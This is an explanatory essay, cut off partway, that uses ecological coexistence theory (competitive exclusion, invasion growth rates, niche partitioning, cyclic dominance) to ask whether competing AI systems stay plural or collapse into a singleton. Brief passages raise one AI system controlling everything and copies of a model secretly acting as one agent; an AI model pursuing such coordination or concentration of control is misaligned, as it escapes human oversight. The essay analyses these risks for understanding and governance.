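# Ecological coexistence mechanisms and whether they could keep competing AI systems plural

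## Competitive exclusion and the test for stable coexistence

In ecology, a coexistence mechanism is a process that lets competing species live in the same place without one displacing the rest. Simple theory predicts that if several species live on the same food in the same place, only the best competitor will remain. This happens in some communities, but most meadows, lakes and forests hold many species with similar needs. Ecologists study coexistence mechanisms to explain what stops the best competitor from taking over.

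The same question arises for AI systems that compete for computing power, data and customers. A *multipolar* state is one in which several independent competitors persist and none controls the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. (The term leaves open who or what that agency is. A world government would qualify, and so would one AI system in control of everything else.)

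Several competitors can become one through exclusion or fusion. In exclusion, one outgrows the others until they disappear. In fusion, competitors merge into one unit that acts and reproduces as a whole. A remedy for exclusion can easily cause fusion, since the surest way for two firms to stop ruining each other is to merge. The question is what prevents exclusion without causing fusion. Ecology has far more to offer on exclusion than on fusion, and its theory of exclusion began with test-tube experiments.

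### Gause's experiments

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist G. F. Gause tested whether two species of *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled pond animals, could last together on a food supply that he renewed every day at a fixed level (*The Struggle for Existence*, 1934). He put twenty individuals of each species into five cubic centimetres of salt solution and fed them a measured dose of one kind of bacterium. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with fresh. Every other day he also washed out the waste. He counted the animals by removing a tenth of the culture each day and destroying the sample, which affected the result.

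*Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* each did well alone. On the lower of two food levels, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64, so a unit of *P. caudatum* used about 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*. In a shared tube, the two species had filled the available space by the fifth day, with about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Gause checked this by calculating that 25 units of *P. caudatum* eat as much as 41 units of *P. aurelia*, and 41 plus 65 is 106, almost exactly the 105 units of *P. aurelia* that the tube could feed. After that, neither species could grow except at the other's expense. Daily sampling removed some of both species, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, replaced its own loss and part of its rival's until *P. caudatum* disappeared. In all his repetitions under these conditions, one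 species displaced the other completely.

Which species won depended on the conditions. The bacterium in the tubes gave off waste products that held *P. caudatum* back. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that without this bacterium *P. caudatum* multiplies faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerates waste better, so the outcome depends on whether speed or tolerance matters more in the tube. An earlier trial paired *P. caudatum* with another protozoan, *Stylonychia*. In a thin oat broth, each *Stylonychia* took up the room of 5.5 *Paramecium*, and *Paramecium* had almost no effect on *Stylonychia*. In a denser broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* was the stronger competitor.

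Gause also grew *P. caudatum* with *Paramecium bursaria*, and both persisted. The usual textbook explanation, as in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, is that *P. caudatum*, like *P. aurelia*, fed mainly on floating bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells. The green algae that *P. bursaria* carries inside its cell may also have helped, since they can supply it with sugars. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment that grew *P. bursaria*, with and without its algae, in competition with two other bacteria-eaters. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one excluded the other when it did not. That experiment did not use *P. caudatum*, so it does not settle why Gause's pair coexisted, but on either explanation *P. bursaria* had a source of food that its rival could not take away.

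### Hardin's principle and the trouble with testing it

Later ecologists named the general rule after Gause, although the American biologist Garrett Hardin thought Gause had never stated it clearly. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), Hardin stated it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He wrote that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same ecological niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the faster population eventually displaces the slower one completely. Hardin then argued that one population always multiplies faster, because no two things in the real world are exactly equal.

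Hardin conceded that nobody can test this principle by itself. If an ecologist mixes two similar species and one dies out, the principle stands. If both survive, the ecologist concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference, and the principle still stands. Hardin compared the principle with Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger system of laws. A reply in the same journal, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), warned that such a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence.

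The reply has a point. The principle is a useful rule of thumb because it prompts people to look for the difference between competitors that persist side by side. But working out how large a difference is enough for coexistence requires equations.

Hardin also applied the idea to economics. He wrote that unrestricted competition ends in monopoly, and that firms that expect to lose try to escape that outcome. They can make a slightly different product, the equivalent of ecological differentiation, or they can form a cartel, which is a partial form of fusion. A cartel keeps the number of firms the same but removes much of their independence, so counting the surviving firms would not reveal the loss.

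### The equations and the invasion test

Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932 worked out the standard mathematical model of two competitors. In one common form it reads:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\,(1 - \alpha_{11}N_1 - \alpha_{12}N_2)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\,(1 - \alpha_{22}N_2 - \alpha_{21}N_1)$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the abundances of the two species, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their growth rates without crowding. Each $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much one individual of species $j$ slows the growth of species $i$. So $\alpha_{11}$ is the effect of species 1 on itself, and $\alpha_{21}$ is the effect of species 1 on species 2.

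To find out whether the two can coexist, suppose that species 1 has the place to itself. It grows until $\alpha_{11}N_1 = 1$, and then stops at $N_1 = 1/\alpha_{11}$. Now add a handful of individuals of species 2, too few to crowd anybody. Put $N_2 \approx 0$ and $N_1 = 1/\alpha_{11}$ into the second equation, and each newcomer grows at the rate

$$r_2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_{21}}{\alpha_{11}}\right).$$

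This is the *invasion growth rate* of species 2, meaning its growth rate when it is rare and its competitor is at its usual abundance. It is positive if $\alpha_{11}$ is larger than $\alpha_{21}$. By the same steps, species 1 can recover from rarity if $\alpha_{22}$ is larger than $\alpha_{12}$. When both conditions hold, each species limits itself more than it limits the other, and coexistence is stable because whichever species becomes rare tends to recover. Anything that increases a species' limits on itself relative to its limits on the other is a *stabilising mechanism*. A common source is a trade-off, where getting better at one task reduces ability at another.

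Ecologists often repackage the four coefficients into two numbers:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{12}\,\alpha_{21}}{\alpha_{11}\,\alpha_{22}}} \qquad\qquad \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{21}\,\alpha_{22}}{\alpha_{12}\,\alpha_{11}}}$$

The first, $\rho$, is the *niche overlap*. It is near 0 when the species hardly interfere with each other and 1 when a rival does as much harm, on average, as a member of one's own species. The second, the *fitness ratio*, compares how badly crowding of any sort hurts species 2 with how badly it hurts species 1. A value above 1 means species 1 is the stronger competitor overall. The *fitness difference* is how far this ratio is from 1.

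Multiplying the two numbers gives $\alpha_{21}/\alpha_{11}$, and dividing $\rho$ by the fitness ratio gives $\alpha_{12}/\alpha_{22}$. The invasion test requires both of these to be below 1, which is the same as requiring

$$\rho < \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} < \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

So the less two competitors overlap, the more unequal they can be and still coexist.

Suppose both species limit themselves with strength 1, species 2 harms species 1 with strength 0.5, and species 1 harms species 2 with strength 0.8. The overlap is $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63, so coexistence requires a fitness ratio between 0.63 and 1.58. The ratio is $\sqrt{0.8/0.5}$, or 1.26, so both species persist, and solving the equations for zero growth gives abundances of 0.83 and 0.33. Species 2 is the weaker competitor, but when rare it grows at a fifth of its maximum rate. If the harm from species 1 to species 2 rises from 0.8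 to 1.1, the overlap rises to 0.74, the upper limit falls to 1.35, and the fitness ratio rises to 1.48. The ratio is now above the limit, so species 2 declines when rare and disappears.

Gause's figures fit the same scheme. He measured harm by relative food consumption, so one unit of *P. caudatum* counts as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, and one unit of *P. aurelia* counts as 0.61 units of *P. caudatum*. These multiply to 1, so the overlap is complete and the species could coexist only if their fitness were exactly equal. But *P. aurelia* regrows faster, and a rough calculation that allows for the daily loss of a tenth of the animals gives it a fitness ratio of about 1.04, which was enough for it to eliminate *P. caudatum*.

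### Near-equality, and who arrives first

A smaller advantage delays the exclusion of the weaker competitor but does not prevent it. Hardin illustrated this with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their joint balance reaches two million dollars, the bank confiscates half, taking from each in proportion to their balances. Only the interest rates change the ratio between the accounts, so the second depositor eventually owns everything. If both start with equal balances, the second depositor needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 per cent of the money. The time is roughly 4.6 divided by the gap between the growth rates, so a gap of one-tenth per year would shorten it to 46 years.

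Equality of this kind also gives no protection against bad luck. If the weaker depositor loses a tenth of his money in an accident, nothing pulls his share back up, whereas a species that drops to a low number in the worked example above rebounds. In *Chesson's coexistence theory*, a review of the framework that the ecologist Peter Chesson built around invasion growth rates, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) complain that people often cite the theory as proof that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably, a conclusion they say it does not support. Similarly, several AI developers whose products score within a few points of each other may be close to equal in fitness, but that doesn't tell us whether one that slips behind will recover.

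At the opposite extreme, the species harm each other strongly. Suppose each harms the other with strength 1.5 and itself with strength 1. The overlap is then 1.5, so coexistence would require a fitness ratio both above 1.5 and below 0.67, which is impossible. Each species, once established, keeps out the other. If both have the same growth rate, whichever starts out more numerous wins, even though the two are otherwise identical, so a lone survivor was not necessarily the better competitor. This is positive frequency dependence, in which a type does better the more common it is. Ecologists suspect something like it in some rainforests where a single tree species dominates.

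Hardin mentions a case that seems somewhat similar and perhaps stranger. For more than ten years, the ecologist Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under certain fixed conditions the surviving species varied, and the experimenters could not control the conditions closely enough to get a constant result.

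### How the test has fared in the field

Ecologists have had a quarter of a century to apply this theory to real communities, and *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?* (Adler, Detto and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. From 1,230 search results, it kept 84 studies that measured the theory's quantities in an actual community, in the field or in the laboratory. Only 24 of these split the invasion growth rate into the contributions of specific mechanisms. A larger, partly overlapping group of 61 estimated niche and fitness differences, which show how strongly a pair of species is stabilised but not which mechanisms stabilise it.

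Twenty of the 24 studies measured the *temporal storage effect*, in which species do well in different years and survive the bad years as seeds or long-lived adults. A rare species can then benefit from its good years without much competition. Two studies measured the effect of natural enemies. None used the framework to examine trade-offs in resource use, the mechanism most textbooks begin with. Almost half of the 84 studies looked at grassland or other herbaceous plants.

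Mechanisms that work without variation in the environment, such as dividing up resources, helped the species studied in an estimated 79 per cent of cases, though this figure combines several mechanisms with the fitness differences between species. The storage effect helped in 69 per cent, but that estimate rests on eight studies, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 84 per cent, so it just includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. Adler and colleagues, several of whom helped to start this line of research, call what they have learned "modest relative to the ambitions some of us had 25 years ago".

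They also write that they do not know how much to trust the invasion growth rates calculated from these models. Sixty-four of the studies fitted a model to data, and only six of those checked it against independent data. Checking matters because the invasion growth rate is a prediction of how a species would grow at very low numbers with its rivals at full strength, which the researchers have usually not observed.

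Several of the reviewed studies found that evolutionary distance between species is associated more with fitness differences than with niche differences. Distantly related species might be expected to coexist more easily because they need different things, but they more often differed in competitive ability than in their needs. Studies of plants and their soil microbes found that feedback between the two can stabilise a pair of plants, but often favours one so strongly that the other is lost anyway. A list of differences between two AI products would therefore not be evidence that both will last. That depends on whether the differences make each product limit its own growth more than its rival's.

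Adler and colleagues describe several limits of the invasion test. Some species can grow only above a certain density, for instance because individuals must find mates. Such a species fails the test when rare but could persist once common. In small or strongly fluctuating populations, a positive invasion growth rate does not guarantee long survival, because a rare species can die out by chance before it has time to increase. With more than two species, the basic test assumes that the rest of the community can coexist after any one member is removed, though newer methods relax this assumption. Barabás and colleagues add that Chesson's theory applies to small fluctuations around conditions whose statistical properties stay constant over time, and that it works poorly for very large communities.

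### What would count as a population of AI systems

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses population and ecosystem models from theoretical ecology to derive three indicators for assessing the risk from AI applications, with governance in mind. To use the invasion test to ask whether one competitor or many will persist, we first have to decide what $N$ stands for, and there is more than one reasonable answer.

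It could stand for a developer's model line, the succession of models that one company releases. The natural measure of growth is then the company's share of use or revenue, since revenue pays for the next training run and the machines that serve customers. Exclusion would mean that the company stops developing models.

It could also stand for running copies of a model, with growth meaning a rising share of computing capacity. Running copies come closest to organisms, because each one occupies hardware that nothing else can use at the same time, and operators start and stop copies all the time. If two companies sell services built on the same underlying model, they count as two competitors by revenue but as one population by running copies.

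Or $N$ could stand for a strategy, such as a trading rule or a way of playing a game. A strategy spreads when others copy it or when the people who use it gain capital. One strategy could take over completely while every company that uses it stays in business.

For any of these, shares are a better measure than absolute size when the whole market is growing. Suppose two developers start with ten units of revenue each, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 20 per cent. After five years the slower one has two and a half times its original revenue and about 7 per cent of the market. Its accounts look healthy, but by the standard of the invasion test it is heading for exclusion, because the test requires a developer with a small share to grow faster than the market.

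A singleton is defined by decision-making, which none of these measures captures. A company with every customer in the world would still answer to courts and governments. Copies of one model serving thousands of separate firms could in principle act together as one agent, and market share statistics would not show it. The equations would not show it either, because $N_1$ and $N_2$ can each fall to zero but no term lets them combine into a single unit. Two competitors could therefore pass the invasion test and still merge.

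The mathematics also needs several assumptions that fit Gause's tubes better than they fit AI companies:

- The populations stay distinct. Hardin required that they do not interbreed, while AI developers hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and can train on the outputs of each other's models. Such borrowing shrinks fitness differences, and by making the products more alike it probably raises the overlap too.
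- The coefficients stay fixed while the competition plays out. They changed even between two oat broths. If a larger share of the market buys better research, a developer's competitive strength depends on its own abundance, and the test at low numbers will give a different answer from a test between equals.
- The resident has settled before the newcomer arrives. Developers tend to replace their models before the market has adjusted to the last ones, so there may be no "usual abundance" to measure against.
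- Small populations can grow at all. Training a leading model has a large fixed cost, so a developer below a certain size may fail for the same reason as an animal that cannot find a mate. A failed invasion by a start-up would then say little about whether two large developers could persist together.

Companies also differ from paramecia in how they respond to competition, which bears on fusion. Paramecia respond only by growing faster or slower. A company that sees its share falling can cut its prices, look for a niche, ask a government for protection or sell itself to the leader, all long before slower growth would have eliminated it.

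## Wildflowers that divide a poor soil

The two *Paramecium* species that lasted together in Gause's tubes probably lived on partly different food. Ecologists call it *niche partitioning* when competitors coexist because different resources, places or times limit them. Any two plants in a meadow differ in some way, but it is hard to show that their differences keep both of them there. In 2009, Jonathan Levine of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Janneke HilleRisLambers of the University of Washington published an experiment that tried to show this by removing the effect of the differences and following what happened to the community.

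### The serpentine experiment

They worked on rocky outcrops in Santa Barbara County, where serpentine rock breaks down into a nutrient-poor soil that supports many small annual plants. They chose nine wildflowers and one grass. In Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*, Levine granted that the ten species look rather similar. But the grass's roots reach down 50 centimetres, while those of a sage, *Salvia columbariae*, reach 169. One species has shed half its seed by mid-April and another not until late August. The share of buried seeds that survive a year ranges from 16 to 68 per cent across the species.

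Annual plants live for one season, so a short equation can describe their numbers. If species $i$ competes with species $j$, its seeds in the soil multiply from one year to the next by

$$\frac{N_{i,t+1}}{N_{i,t}} = s_i(1-g_i) + \frac{g_i\,\lambda_i}{1+\alpha_{ii}\,g_iN_{i,t}+\alpha_{ij}\,g_jN_{j,t}}.$$

Here $g$ is the fraction of seeds that germinate, $s$ is the fraction of ungerminated seeds that survive in the soil, and $\lambda$ is the number of seeds that a plant makes without neighbours. The $\alpha$ terms measure crowding, as before. To estimate them, the researchers found patches 15 centimetres across that a single species had nearly filled, and counted the seeds that plants there produced. They compared eight equations for the effect of crowding and kept the one that best fitted the counts.

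To remove the niche differences, they assumed that each species harms its competitor exactly as much as it harms itself, which sets the niche overlap to 1. Suppose that species $j$ has already adjusted to however many of species $i$ there are. Species $i$ then multiplies by

$$s_i(1-g_i) + \frac{g_i\lambda_i}{\eta_j}, \qquad \eta_j = \frac{g_j\lambda_j}{1-s_j(1-g_j)}.$$

$N_i$ has dropped out, so species $i$ grows at the same rate whether it is rare or common. The quantity $\eta$ is the number of new seeds a species makes, when uncrowded, for every seed that germinates or dies. The species with the highest $\eta$ displaces the others.

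Without niche differences, the predicted growth rates of the ten species varied by several orders of magnitude. *Salvia* would have made up 99.9 per cent of the community within 15 years. In a second method, which simulated all ten species together with identical competition coefficients, *Salvia* took 29 years to reach that share.

The researchers then tested this prediction in the field. They sowed every plot with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided equally by weight among the ten species. In the control plots, they harvested the seed, added their estimate of what remained in the soil, scaled the total back to 15 grams per square metre and sowed that mixture in a new plot next door. In the other plots, they measured the plants' survival and seed production, calculated how each species would have grown without niche differences, and sowed the resulting mixture. After two generations,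 the control plots had over 50 per cent more Shannon diversity than the others. This index rises with the number of species and the evenness of their shares. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss of diversity in either group, because fewer than one in 10,000 of the 100,000 simulations of ten identical species ended with diversity that low.

An equation decided what went into the plots without niche differences, so the loss of diversity there is only as believable as the equation. Levine told Pacific Standard that about a tenth of his colleagues did not believe the result, and that removing all niche differences with mathematics "still seems a little bit too good to be true". In a further experiment that did not depend on that step, the researchers sowed the species in different proportions and found that population growth rates increased when species became rare. This is negative frequency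 dependence, which the invasion test is designed to detect.

Some species benefited much more than others. *Niche and neutral controls over the coexistence of serpentine annual plants* describes early results from the same kind of community, in which *Micropus californicus* gained little from being rare because so few of its seeds germinated that most of its population never met any competition. From three years of data on the ten species, Hille Ris Lambers and Levine concluded in *Niche differences and fitness differences drive competitive coexistence and exclusion* (2013) that niche differences were critical for about six. Two or three others were strong competitors that did well with or without them.

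The experiment removed every niche difference at once, so it could not show which ones helped the species coexist. Levine suspected root depth and the length of the growing season. If deep-rooted plants become very common, they use up what they need from the deep soil, and shallow-rooted plants gain an advantage.

### Could the competitors simply be equal?

The main rival explanation is *neutral theory*, which the American ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book. It attributes a community's diversity to the similarity of its species. Levine compared niche partitioning to a Mercedes and a Hyundai, which appeal to different customers, and neutrality to airlines that, in the words of UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*, "offer the same route for the same price".

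In a neutral model, every individual has the same prospects whatever its species. Births, deaths and dispersal happen at random, so the abundance of each species drifts up and down. Drift would eventually eliminate all species but one, but it can be slow enough for newly evolved species to replace those lost. Neutral models reproduce some well-known patterns, such as how the number of species rises with area and how many species are common or rare, even though the assumption of equal prospects sounds implausible for real plants.

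Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, replied that models with niche differences produce very similar patterns, so the patterns cannot settle the argument. They also pointed out that neutrality is a special case of the theory in the previous section, with no stabilisation and no fitness difference. Ecologists should therefore measure how much stabilisation and fitness difference a community has.

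Their examples use a simpler version of the annual-plant equation, without buried seeds. Suppose one species makes 9.8 seeds per plant and its rival makes 10.2, and they have no niche differences. The weaker species shrinks by about 4 per cent a year when rare. If they instead make 8.1 and 11.9 seeds, but each harms the other only 55 per cent as much as it harms itself, the weaker species grows by about 16 per cent a year when rare, so both persist. If the gap then widens to 7.2 and 12.8 seeds, the weaker species again shrinks by about 4 per cent a year. A nearly equal pair can therefore lose a member just as fast as a very unequal pair with large niche differences.

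Adler, Ellner and Levine (2010), in *Coexistence of perennial plants*, fitted models to long-term records of four common species in Idaho sagebrush country, three of them grasses. With niche differences in place, all four could increase when rare, although only three persisted indefinitely in simulations with random variation. When the researchers removed the niche differences from the model, one grass excluded the other three species, but this took 300 to 400 years. The species were close to equal in fitness, as neutral theory would suggest, yet the stabilising mechanisms were much stronger than coexistence required. These mechanisms acted mostly on the establishment of new plants, and fluctuations from year to year contributed less than mechanisms that work in constant conditions. Adler (2015), in *Large niche differences emerge at the recruitment stage to stabilize grassland coexistence*,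 also found small fitness differences and strong stabilisation in five plant communities of western North America.

A neutral community depends on new species to replace those it loses, and a market of equally good firms would likewise need a steady supply of new companies.

### Tilman's rule for one resource and for two

The coefficients $\alpha$ describe how much competitors harm each other, but not why. In 1982, the ecologist David Tilman published a theory that derives the outcome of competition from the resources species compete for.

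Suppose several species compete for one resource, such as nitrogen, and $R$ is the amount of it in the soil. Species $j$ takes up the resource at rate $a_j$ and loses a fraction $d$ of its population per unit of time, so its growth rate is $a_jR - d$. When species $j$ lives alone, it grows and uses up the resource until $R$ falls to

$$R^*_j = \frac{d}{a_j},$$

the level at which it just replaces its losses. The species with the lowest $R^*$ wins. For example, let $d$ be 0.1 a day, and let species A and B have uptake rates of 0.05 and 0.04. $R^*$ is then 2 for A and 2.5 for B. If A arrives where B has settled, it finds 2.5 units of the resource and grows by 0.025 a day. If B arrives where A has settled, it finds only 2 units and shrinks by 0.02 a day. Plankton in the laboratory have often followed this rule, but ecologists have tested it less often on larger organisms, partly because it is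 difficult to arrange for only one resource to run short.

With two essential resources, coexistence becomes possible. Suppose species 1 can survive on 1 unit of nitrogen but needs 3 of phosphorus, and species 2 can survive on 1 unit of phosphorus but needs 3 of nitrogen. When both resources are at 3 units, phosphorus limits species 1 and nitrogen limits species 2. If species 1 uses relatively more phosphorus and species 2 relatively more nitrogen, each mostly depletes the resource that limits its own growth, and the two coexist stably. If consumption is reversed, each mostly depletes the resource that limits the other, and whichever species establishes itself first wins.

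Partitioning therefore requires a trade-off. A species that could survive on less nitrogen and less phosphorus than its rival would win whichever was scarcer. The supply of the two resources also has to stay within a certain range. If the plot gets enough nitrogen fertiliser, both species run short of phosphorus first, the one-resource rule applies, and species 2 takes over.

Species can also coexist on a single resource if they use it at different times. According to *Competition for water and species coexistence in phenologically structured annual plant communities* (2022), annual plants that compete only for water can coexist this way. Early species have a short season but grow quickly, and late species escape competition once the early ones have gone to seed.

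In *Small rainfall changes drive substantial changes in plant coexistence*, Van Dyke, Levine and Kraft (2022) tested how much supply matters by growing six Californian annuals in pairs under normal rain and under 20 per cent less. Without competitors, four of the six species made about as many seeds in the drier plots as in the normal ones. But the fitted model predicted that the drier conditions would change whether ten of the 15 pairs could coexist. Four pairs could coexist only with normal rain and six only with less.

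The size of this effect is in doubt. Armitage (2024), in *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour*, refitted the data with other competition equations, three of which predicted withheld data better than the original. Under one of the three, only four pairs had probably switched, and the first analysis had not counted two of those as switches. Even with the original equation, only nine of the 30 predictions were clearly for either coexistence or exclusion. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about any particular pair, though the theory still gives good reason to expect the outcome to depend on supply.

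### When one type can do both jobs

Plants need both nitrogen and phosphorus, but some resources can substitute for each other, such as two kinds of prey or two groups of customers. In that case, a generalist that uses both can compete with specialists that each use one. To see which wins, let $x$ be a type's skill at the first task and $y$ its skill at the second, and suppose that every possible type lies on the curve

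$$x^s + y^s = 1.$$

A specialist scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other. A generalist that is equally good at both scores $2^{-1/s}$ on each, which is 0.71 under a weak trade-off ($s = 2$) and 0.25 under a strong one ($s = 0.5$).

We can use Tilman's reasoning to work out which types survive, assuming that the scores are uptake rates and that every type loses a fraction $d$ of its population per unit of time. Two specialists, one for each resource, reduce both resources to the level $d$. A rare generalist then takes in $d(x+y)$ and loses $d$, so it increases only if $x + y$ is greater than 1. When the trade-off is weak ($s = 2$), the sum is 1.41 and the generalist spreads. It reduces both resources to $0.71d$, which is too little for either specialist, so both specialists disappear. When the trade-off is strong ($s = 0.5$), the sum is 0.5, so the generalist cannot spread and the specialists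 coexist.

A generalist that can put more into both skills can overcome even a strong trade-off. Suppose this multiplies both its scores by $c$. When $s = 0.5$, it scores $c/4$ on each task, so it beats the specialists at their own tasks once $c$ exceeds 4. It displaces them sooner, once $c$ exceeds 2, when it is still only half as good as each specialist at that specialist's task, because it lives on both resources and can survive when each is scarcer. When $s = 2$, it displaces the specialists even at $c = 1$, and it beats them at their own tasks once $c$ exceeds 1.41.

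This assumes that maintaining the extra skill does not increase the generalist's losses. If the losses also rise by the factor $c$, the factor cancels, and the generalist again needs $x + y$ greater than 1. The same question matters for language models, since a larger training run may improve a model at many tasks at once but also costs more.

Companies, unlike plants, can combine specialists. A company that owns two specialised models scores 1 on both tasks, which no single model on the curve can do. A strong trade-off may therefore keep several kinds of model in use without keeping several companies in business, and it may give specialised companies a reason to merge.

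### Good years and bad years

In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson described what he called the *paradox of the plankton*. A lake can hold dozens of species of floating algae that all need light and the same few nutrients, in water that wind and currents keep mixed. The rule for one resource, or for a handful, predicts far fewer species. Hutchinson suggested that the seasons change which species has the advantage before any can exclude the rest.

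Changing conditions alone are not enough for species to coexist, because good and bad years can average out, and then the species with the better average still wins. In the 1980s, Peter Chesson and Robert Warner used the example of coral reef fish to work out what else is necessary, which is the storage effect described in the previous section.

Suppose two fish species share a reef where every territory has an owner. Each year, a tenth of the adults die, and young fish take over the empty territories in proportion to how many young each species produced. Species A produces four times as many young per adult as species B in odd years, and a quarter as many in even years. If A is rare, its population multiplies by $0.9 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$ in a good year and by $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.925$ in a bad one, so it grows by about 20 per cent over the two years. The same holds for B when B is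 rare, so both species persist.

Now suppose all the adults die every year. A quadruples in a good year and shrinks to a quarter of that in a bad one, so it ends where it started. The years vary as much as before, but no adults survive to carry A through the bad ones. If both species have their good years at the same time, A also gains nothing from being rare, because its competitor produces as many young in those years. A species therefore needs good times of its own and a way to survive the bad ones.

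Rainfall can also promote coexistence by changing how strongly plants compete. *Rainfall variability promotes coexistence mainly through fluctuating competition* (Journal of Ecology Blog, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing the variation in competition ended coexistence for four of five coexisting pairs. Removing the variation in each species' direct response to rain did not change the outcome for any pair.

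### What niche partitioning needs

In constant conditions, the number of coexisting types can't exceed the number of factors that separately limit their growth, however many other differences the types have. AI developers might serve different industries and still compete for a single limiting resource if a shortage of chips holds them all back.

Each type must be the better competitor for at least one limiting factor, and it must use relatively more of the factor that most limits its own growth, so that it limits itself more than it limits its rivals. A trade-off must also prevent any type from being best at everything. A developer faces no such trade-off if it can copy a rival's speciality without getting worse at its own work, or if extra revenue improves all of its products at little extra cost.

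The supply of the limiting factors has to stay balanced enough that no single one limits every competitor. Competitors that divide up time also need reserves, which for a company might be savings or long contracts that last until its product is ahead again. Even then, the niche differences have to be large enough to offset the gap in competitive ability. They were large enough in the Idaho sagebrush, but some of the serpentine wildflowers still lost out to stronger competitors.

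## Three strains of E. coli that coexist only when contact is local

Niche partitioning requires each competitor to be the best at something. Competitors can also persist if each one beats a second and loses to a third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ecologists call this *cyclic dominance*. Its best-known laboratory test used three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which coexisted only when each cell competed mainly with its neighbours.

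### How the strains beat each other

Some *E. coli* cells carry a small ring of DNA, called a plasmid, that has the gene for a *colicin*, a toxin that kills closely related bacteria. The plasmid also has a gene that protects the cell from the toxin. A cell has to burst to release the colicin, and about 3 per cent of producing cells do so, according to *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*. The toxin can stop the growth of sensitive cells up to 0.4 millimetres away.

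A sensitive cell can become resistant through a mutation that alters the surface protein the colicin uses to enter. Cells also take in nutrients through that protein, so a resistant strain grows more slowly than a sensitive one. It can still grow faster than the producer, because carrying the plasmid slows the producer's growth. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer.

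In 2002, Benjamin Kerr of Stanford University and three colleagues published an experiment with three such strains. They first grew the strains in pairs for a day and compared how far each had multiplied:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\ln(x_F/x_0)}{\ln(y_F/y_0)}.$$

Here $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the starting densities and $x_F$ and $y_F$ the densities a day later, so $w$ is the number of doublings of strain $x$ for each doubling of strain $y$. In liquid, the resistant strain doubled 0.59 times for each doubling of the sensitive strain and 1.91 times for each doubling of the producer. On the surface of a plate, the figures were 0.73 and 1.90. The researchers did not calculate $w$ for the producer against the sensitive strain, but colicin dropped on a layer of sensitive cells left a large clear hole.

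### The flask and the two kinds of plate

Kerr's team then grew all three strains together in three environments, with three replicates of each. In the flask, they shook the bacteria in liquid broth and moved a small sample to fresh broth every 24 hours. On the static plate, they placed droplets of the pure strains in a pattern of 31 points on a jelly surface. Every day they pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which copied the pattern. For the mixed plate they did the same, except that they pressed the old plate onto the velvet four times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

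All three strains stayed at high density on the static plate throughout the week-long experiment, or about 66 generations. In the flask and on the mixed plate, the sensitive strain and then the producer fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain, which neither grew fastest nor made the toxin. Since the mixed plate had the same surface and food as the static one, the mixing must have caused the loss. It spread toxin and producers to sensitive cells everywhere and wiped them out. That removed the only strain that could outgrow the resistant one, which then displaced the producer.

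Photographs of the static plate showed patches of the resistant strain advancing on the producer, and the producer advancing on the sensitive strain across a thin empty strip that the toxin had cleared. The researchers could not see the sensitive strain advance on the resistant one, because the two grew to similar densities. They inferred that it did because the sensitive strain did not steadily decline. A single droplet can nearly cover a plate in a week, so the strains did not coexist simply because they were too far apart to meet. Other starting patterns and proportions gave similar results.

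The team stopped after a week because sensitive cells had begun to mutate into new resistant ones, visible as dense spots inside the producer's patches. If resistance handicapped these mutants less than the original resistant strain, they could upset the cycle. The experiment therefore shows coexistence over 66 generations, with little evolution. To study longer periods, the team simulated a grid of 62,500 sites. When each cell interacted only with the eight sites around it, all three strains lasted at least 10,000 turnovers of the grid over a substantial range of conditions. When each cell interacted with the whole grid, the three never coexisted that long. Even with local contact, the community could collapse if the handicap from resistance or toxin production was too large or too small.

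### Why the cycle fails when everyone meets everyone

Robert May and Warren Leonard published the standard equations for cyclic competition in 1975. In a symmetrical version, the abundances of types A, B and C change as follows:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(1 - a - \alpha b - \beta c)$$

$$\frac{db}{dt} = b\,(1 - b - \alpha c - \beta a)$$

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\,(1 - c - \alpha a - \beta b)$$

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each type slows its own growth with strength 1, the growth of the type it beats with strength $\beta > 1$, and the growth of the type it loses to with strength $\alpha < 1$.

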